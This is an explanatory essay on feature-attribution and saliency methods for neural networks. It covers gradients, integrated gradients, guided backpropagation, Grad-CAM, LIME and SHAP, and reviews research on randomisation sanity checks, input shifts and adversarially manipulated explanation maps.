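# Why unreliable interpretability methods stay in use after they are criticised

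## What do saliency and attribution methods claim to show?

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining a trained machine learning model's output on one input. It gives each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review or an entry on a loan application, a score for its contribution to the output. For images, software usually draws the scores over the picture as a heat map, called a saliency map. Most of the best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. From 2017 on, critics published tests that some of them failed, but many remain in wide use.

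### Models, weights and gradients

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes the colour values of the pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "wolf" or "husky". Training typically starts from random weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so whatever the model has learned from the data is in the weights.

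A neural network is a model built in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of m layers as

f(x) = Wₘ φ(Wₘ₋₁ φ( … φ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + bₘ₋₁) + bₘ

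where x is the input, the Ws are weights, the bs are learned constants and φ is the non-linear function. Anyone who has the model can read every number in this formula. But there are often millions of them, and reading them does not tell a person why one photograph came out as "wolf".

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. The slope for input xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output rises when xᵢ increases slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, so gradients take very little computation.

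### What people wanted the scores for

One use was debugging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After the students saw explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 named snow.

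Developers also hoped to find bias with these methods. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. It turned out that 78% of the doctor images in the training set showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. When the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

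Attribution methods have also been proposed for justifying decisions. US law requires a lender who refuses credit to state the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to use these methods to generate those reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision. All of these uses assume that the scores describe the model. If they do not, the developer repairs the wrong fault and the applicant receives a false reason.

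### Methods built on the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case. If a class score is just a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the coefficients of that approximation are the gradient. The plain gradient method therefore scores input i as

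∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues drew the map by taking the absolute values of the class score's gradient and keeping the largest one across each pixel's colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. It also shows that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network in shares, reduces to the same product in networks with piecewise linear units, provided the calculation includes the bias terms b.

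The gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to each input, while gradient times input measures each input's contribution relative to zero. For example, the model f = 3a − 2b outputs 6 when a = 2 and b = 0. The gradient is (3, −2), so raising a would increase the output and raising b would decrease it. Gradient times input is (6, 0), which attributes the whole output to a. Both results are correct, but a user who saw only the second could wrongly conclude that the model ignores b.

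The gradient has a blind spot where a function goes flat. Let f = min(x, 1), so that the output rises with x up to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x went from 2 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to argue for a different method, integrated gradients:

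IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal, such as an all-black image. The method averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. For 3a − 2b the slopes never change, so integrated gradients from zero give (6, 0), the same as gradient times input.

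The scores from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. But someone must choose the baseline, and the scores depend on that choice. For example, the attribution for min(x, 1) at x = 2 would be 0 if the baseline were x′ = 1.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also stops it wherever the backward signal is negative. This makes the pictures much sharper, but they no longer show the gradient of the model's function. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that,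 because the rule discards negative signals, the method also cannot identify the parts of an input that count against a class.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern in different regions of the image; in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, a grid had 14 by 14 cells. For a class score y and feature maps A¹, A² and so on, the method computes

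αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all cells of map k

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

The weight αₖ estimates how much pattern k matters for the class, and the ReLU keeps only the regions that support the class. Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, so its maps look like soft blobs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation image to recover fine detail.

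Some procedures, such as SmoothGrad, build on another method. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the maps that the other method produces for them, to reduce speckle. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad alongside the methods above.

### Methods that query the model from outside

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and makes thousands of altered copies in which random pieces are missing. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple stand-in model, usually a weighted sum with a handful of terms, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME picks the stand-in g that minimises

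L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the error of g as an imitation of f, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to x, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights of g are the attribution. They describe the model only near this one input, and if the model bends sharply even there, no weighted sum may fit it well.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with no features fixed and add them one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in the expected output when it joins, and average that credit over every possible order of joining. For M features this gives

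φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where v(S) is the expected output when the features in S have their actual values. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method has three properties together. The scores and a base value add up to the output; an absent feature scores zero; and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Exact calculation requires going through every subset of features, so practical versions approximate.

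For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For 3a − 2b at (2, 0), the scores are again (6, 0) if both inputs average 0. If both average 1, the scores are (3, 2), and b gets positive credit because its weight is negative and its value is below average. The scores also depend on how v(S) is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish filling in the missing features independently of the known ones from filling them in with values that typically accompany the known ones. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, and real features seldom are.

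Sarpong and Commey conclude in their survey that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they warn against reading the scores as causal effects. For example, a high score for income in a credit model does not generally show how a pay rise would change the prediction for an applicant, because the rise might also alter the applicant's debts and savings.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

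In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a plausible explanation is convincing regardless of whether it is faithful and whether the model was correct.

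A saliency map that highlights a dog's face is plausible because a person would look at the face, but the network may have relied on the grass. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf looks like a poor explanation of "wolf", but if it is faithful, it shows a developer that the network is relying on the background. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending for the model's actual reasoning.

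*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on training that constrains a model's attributions, using planted shortcuts. The training could make explanations more plausible without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut, and it could improve the model's behaviour without making the explanations more plausible.

Complete faithfulness may be unattainable. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation of a network is arguably the whole network, which nobody can read. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

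### Why ground truth is usually missing

Measuring faithfulness would be easy with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the correct explanation, but there is normally none for a deep network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. Labels showing where the object is do not help, because they show what the model should have used rather than what it did use. When a saliency map looks wrong, either the map or the model may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish the two cases.

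Mathematics alone does not determine which attribution is correct. An image has thousands of pixels and the model returns one score for the class, so infinitely many sets of pixel scores add up to that score. Extra requirements rule out some of these sets but do not always leave only one. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because the smaller input sets the result. The Shapley approach assigns ½ to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

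Researchers have found partial substitutes for knowing the correct explanation of a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so the correct features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But such models can be understood without LIME, and the test doesn't show that LIME works as well on deep networks. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when patches of an image are covered. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because a photograph with a patch missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score can change for that reason alone.

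Such substitutes can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues examine two measures based on the words an explanation selects. Sufficiency measures whether those words alone preserve the model's score, and comprehensiveness measures whether deleting them lowers it. If a classifier returns "positive" whenever a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and a review contains both, an explanation that selects only "superb" does perfectly on sufficiency and gets zero on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

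### Three senses of "unreliable"

Without ground truth, critics have mostly looked for symptoms of failure, and the word "unreliable" covers three of them.

A method is insensitive to the model if its scores barely change when the model changes radically. The gradient of f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so its scores change when the weights do. A procedure that highlighted the centre of every photograph would be completely insensitive, but it would still look convincing whenever the object was in the middle. Adebayo and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of invariances, which are changes to a model or its data that leave an explanation unchanged. A method is unsuitable for any task that depends on something to which the method is invariant. Debugging, for example, depends on the model's weights, so a method that is invariant to them is unsuitable for it.

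A method is unstable under irrelevant changes if its scores change when nothing important has changed. One stability requirement is that two nearly identical inputs with the same output should get similar explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues add a requirement about the model: any two networks that return the same output on every input must get identical scores, even if their weights differ. This second requirement is more open to dispute. It suits a user who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but someone interested in the internal computation could accept different explanations for networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

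Finally, a method may be unhelpful for the user's task, meaning that people who see its explanations do no better at catching errors, choosing between models or making decisions than people who do not. Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be helpful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the explanations reveal nothing about how the model reached its output. A faithful map is also of little use to a doctor who cannot interpret it.

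## What did the randomisation tests find, and do the findings hold?

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested the concern about insensitivity by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. A map that explains what the network learned should change when this happens. The test works without ground truth, because researchers can see whether two maps are the same without knowing what the correct map looks like.

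### How the tests work

The weight test starts with a trained network, one image and its saliency map. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with random ones and drew the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. Separately, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

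In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it reached more than 95% accuracy on those same images. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. For example, if a method produces the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

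The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adebayo and colleagues randomised it in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One version keeps the signs of the scores, and the other uses absolute values, so that a strongly negative pixel counts the same as a strongly positive one. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. As a calibration, the paper compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of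 zero. It set no cut-off for passing, so the verdicts involve some judgement.

### Results by method

The plain gradient passed both tests, because its map changed greatly when either the weights or the labels were randomised. The map from its SmoothGrad variant also changed greatly in the label test.

Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that Grad-CAM passed. Its maps changed under cascading randomisation and became more disconnected in the label test. The numerical evidence is less clear, since Grad-CAM's SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed. This may be because smooth blobs look alike even when they are in different places.

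Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change under cascading randomisation in any of the networks. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights of a network trained on X-rays of children's bones, the guided backpropagation maps from before and after were virtually indistinguishable. In the label test the maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

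Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The multiplication by the input explains the split. Take an image of four pixels with the values (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black. Suppose the trained network's gradient is (0.9, −0.4, 0.7, −0.5) and the randomised network's is (−0.3, 0.8, −0.6, 0.9). Gradient times input then gives

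trained: (0, 0, 0.7, −0.5)

randomised: (0, 0, −0.6, 0.9)

The same two pixels stand out, although the gradients are unrelated. The rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.78. With signs it is −1, because both signs happen to have flipped. In a real image only some signs flip, so the signed correlation averages near zero. A viewer who sees only absolute values sees the input image in both cases.

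### Is the multiplication a fault?

An early version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the broader claim that explanations from random and trained networks are similar both visually and quantitatively. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients replied in a note (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline integrated gradients give each black pixel a score of zero in any network. These shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute values towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what results from multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, it fell to zero. They did not claim to show that the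 method is trustworthy, and they conceded that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers. The full paper reports the correlations both with and without absolute values.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the resemblance comes from the multiplier (x − x′). They ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without it. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and the SSIM between the original and later maps was almost halved.

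They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether sentences are positive or negative. Its maps changed when the weights changed, with or without the multiplier. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the scores for those numbers are summed to give one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so no outline of the input remains in the map. The averages covered only ten inputs, but the result is a good reason not to assume that findings about photographs apply to text.

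Whether the multiplier is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The zeros in the four-pixel example are correct as estimates of contribution relative to black, and without the multiplier, integrated gradients scores no longer add up to the change in output. The problem is that people see the outline of a bird in the map and take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier.

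### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it cannot explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked very similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with what people consider relevant, such as the outline of a bird, and they warn that this encourages confirmation bias.

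They showed how edges can appear without any learning. Consider a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies the ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs:

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if not. Across a uniform surface the ReLUs all have the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. At an edge some are active and others are not, the sum changes and the edge shows up in the map. A random filter produces this effect too. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks.

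### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had published a stronger explanation a few months before the full paper, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They studied a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and an output layer with random weights. They proved that with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class approximates the input image.

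The argument runs as follows. A filter w is active on an image patch y only if w · y > 0, that is, if it points at least roughly in the same direction as y. Over many random filters the sideways parts cancel, so the average of the active filters is proportional to y. The backward pass combines the active filters, each scaled by its output weight V:

map at patch y ∝ average of h(V) × w over all filters, with w set to zero where w · y ≤ 0

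For the plain gradient, h(V) = V. Random output weights are negative as often as positive, so the terms cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so h(V) = max(V, 0), which has a positive average. The terms therefore don't cancel, and the patch reappears. A different class has different output weights, but h(V) still has a positive average, so the resulting image is the same.

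In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The first layer typically learns to detect edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background, leaving a clean drawing of the main object. Nie and colleagues tested this theory on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers. For each of 10,000 photographs, they used gradients and guided backpropagation to draw maps for two randomly chosen classes. On average, the two gradient maps differed from each other much more than the two guided backpropagation maps did.

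They also found that randomising the final, fully connected layers barely changed how the guided backpropagation map looked, while randomising the first convolutional layer blurred it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they called the map independent of the model. The map depends on the early filters, but hardly at all on the layers that turn the detected patterns into a decision.

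*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a related proof for methods that keep only positive contributions as they pass the signal back through the network, including some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. In these methods, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under the proof's conditions, a long chain of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting signal to the same direction. The map is therefore nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain.

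In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) brought guided backpropagation and these positive-only methods under one theory. They generalised the recovery theorem and tested a prediction that separates their theory from the rank-1 proof. If the final layers made no difference, deleting their weights would affect the maps no more than randomising them. But in VGG-16, setting most of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content, while randomising them changed the maps far less. The final layers therefore do affect the maps, but random weights preserve what the maps depend on.

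Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the information from the input that a network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. This gives the methods a different purpose but doesn't justify using them for the original one. A network with random weights also yields a detailed map, even though it has learned nothing about which details matter.

### Do the failures come from the choice of task?

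Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but argue that the experiments did not establish that guided backpropagation's maps are independent of it. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for the trained network highlights that digit, but a random network may respond to it too, in which case the two maps would match even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they could have the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the model learns and which images the researchers test it on.

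They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different parts of the image. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only pictures from one group of classes determined the label. After they trained a network to 77% accuracy on these pairs, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both pictures. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and guided backpropagation again gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

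Yona and Greenfeld's result disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a model has learned. It fits the theory of partial recovery reasonably well, because training on the pairs could have taught the convolutional layers to filter out the irrelevant pictures. But the original finding still holds for ordinary photographs, where guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for a standard ImageNet classifier as for a network with random weights. The new evidence also consists mainly of example maps, without the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues reported. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to distinguish them.

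A method's result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three networks that locate objects in photographs. On EfficientDet-D0, the explanations from guided backpropagation changed as much as those from integrated gradients. That network contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's rule for them never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation had the lowest sensitivity score in the study. The scores come from visual judgements of 15 detections, so the ranking is rough, but the point about ReLUs follows from the definition of the method.

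### Noise and leftover structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although it does worse than both when the weights are randomised. They found two reasons to distrust the randomisation test's ranking.

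One is that noisy maps score well. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's good score may have nothing to do with the model.

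Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no output layer can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to a neuron is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output.

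These are good arguments against ranking methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, because its maps also stayed similar when every layer was random, which left no trained lower layers to explain the similarity. The occlusion result is also inconclusive, because a procedure that outlined the main object in every photograph might do well on it without using the model. Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect on a map.

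In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test by randomising layers from the bottom up and averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. The gradient's advantage shrank slightly, as Binder and colleagues would predict. The largest SSIM gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or the averaging removes only a small part of the noise.

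Their other version drops the comparison of maps. It measures the complexity ξ of a map by the entropy of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and computes

(ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex when the network is randomised, because a random network's output is less certain. They tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

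### Methods designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, showed that a small addition can make a failing method pass the tests. Their method computes gradient times input for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. A class's map keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. For example, if a pixel scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.6 for "8", it is removed from the map for "3".

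With random weights, every class is equally likely to keep a given pixel. Gupta and Arora estimate that with k classes a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the chosen class has a much higher output than the others. Its pixel scores roughly add up to that output, so it keeps enough pixels to form a picture. In Gupta and Arora's experiments, the bird disappeared from the map once any layer was random, but stayed visible with ordinary gradient times input.

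The method passes the test because the competition empties a random network's map. The competition also uses real information about the other classes, and it may remove pixels that support every class equally. But passing does not show that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones, and Gupta and Arora offer no ground truth to check them against. They call for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

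Other developers have cited passing a randomisation test as evidence for a new method. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps pass the weight randomisation test. It also reports results from a test that removes the highlighted pixels and retrains the classifier. This second result is more informative because it depends on which pixels the maps select.

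### What a fail and a pass justify

A method is no use for debugging if its maps stay much the same when all of a model's weights are randomised. Theory and experiment agree that guided backpropagation has this flaw on ordinary ReLU image classifiers, which rules it out for debugging them but not for every network and task. Integrated gradients fails the test when its maps show absolute values, but passes when they keep the signs.

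Passing the weight test does very little to show that an explanation method works. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. But a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass, even though its maps would explain nothing.

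*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) builds this asymmetry into a procedure for interpreting a model's neurons. If either of two null checks fails, the researcher should draw no conclusions from the results. Passing both doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. Seven further checks measure how much the interpretation depends on things like the number and length of the prompts, and the researcher must repeat all nine checks for every new model.

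## Can an explanation change while the model's answer stays the same?

Adebayo and colleagues looked for explanations that stay the same when the model changes. Other critics looked for the opposite fault, explanations that change when the model's answer does not. If a model gave the same diagnosis for two scans that look identical, but a different saliency map for each, a doctor would not know which map to believe.

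### Shifting every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the way the data are encoded and adjusted the model to match. Take a model with one input, f(x) = 2x. If we add 3 to every input and cancel the effect inside the model, we get g(x) = 2x − 6. An input of 1 to the first model is now an input of 4 to the second:

f(1) = 2 × 1 = 2

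g(4) = 2 × 4 − 6 = 2

The two models give the same output for every such pair of inputs. Both have a slope of 2, so the plain gradient method produces the same explanation for both. But gradient times input gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the first model and 2 × 4 = 8 for the second.

The same thing can happen in a neural network. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b. If m is added to every image, changing each neuron's constant to b − w · m cancels the shift, so all later layers receive the same numbers as before. Kindermans and colleagues use the term input invariance for the requirement that an explanation should stay the same when a transformation of the input doesn't affect the model.

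They tested this on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy, shifting the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The maps from the gradient and from guided backpropagation did not change, but those from gradient times input did. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test, although it fails the randomisation tests on ordinary image classifiers.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0 in both models, the method gives 2 and 8, just like gradient times input. But an input of 0 to f corresponds to an input of 3 to g, and if the baseline shifts too, the difference disappears:

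(4 − 3) × 2 = 2

The score of 8 was calculated correctly, since g(0) = −6 and the output rises by 8 between 0 and 4. But a baseline of 0 means something different in the two models. In the digit experiment, 0 stood for black before the shift and white after it. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, the baseline moved with the shift and the maps stayed the same.

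That solution fails if the shift has a pattern. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image, and it appeared in the integrated gradients map because a uniformly dark baseline does not contain the checkerboard. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would remove it from the map, because x − x′ would be unchanged, but the user would have to know about the shift. Normalising the data can also cancel a known shift, but Kindermans and colleagues don't regard this as a general solution.

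This criticism mainly concerns reference points that users do not notice. Suppose a model takes temperature as an input. At 20 degrees Celsius, or 293 kelvin, gradient times input scores temperature almost 15 times as high in kelvin as in Celsius, although the model's predictions are the same. The choice of unit will mislead anyone who reads the score as "how much temperature matters".

### Small changes to an image

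In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the model fixed and changed the image. They took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, an image classifier, had classified correctly, and explained the classifications with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which, like integrated gradients, scores inputs relative to a reference. They then randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The labels did not change, but with all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

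That figure overstates how much the maps visibly changed. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes altered small areas within the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape.

Deliberate changes affected the map much more. An algorithm altered each photograph step by step to move the map as far as possible without changing the label or exceeding the limit for each pixel. In one photograph, the map moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

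Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. Their algorithm altered a photograph to bring its map closer to a target map while keeping the network's output close to the original. They applied it to 100 photographs for each of six methods, including the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. A photograph of a dog received the map of a cat, and another photograph received a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

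The network, VGG-16, gave every altered photograph its original label. Its confidence in every class also stayed nearly the same, which is a stricter condition, and the median change in its outputs was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results on three other networks.

### The geometry behind the changes

All the images that produce a given output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface doesn't change the output, but the gradient changes direction as the surface curves.

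With two inputs, the surface is a curve. If it is a circle of radius r, a step of length s along it turns the gradient by s/r radians. A step of 0.1 therefore turns the gradient by about half a degree when the radius is 10, and by about 57 degrees when the radius is 0.1.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version for networks with smooth non-linear functions. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby images p and p₀ with the same output,

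‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀)

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that area and d is the distance between the images along the surface. The map can therefore change a lot over a short distance only where the surface bends sharply. ReLU networks are an extreme case. Their surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient jumps at every edge.

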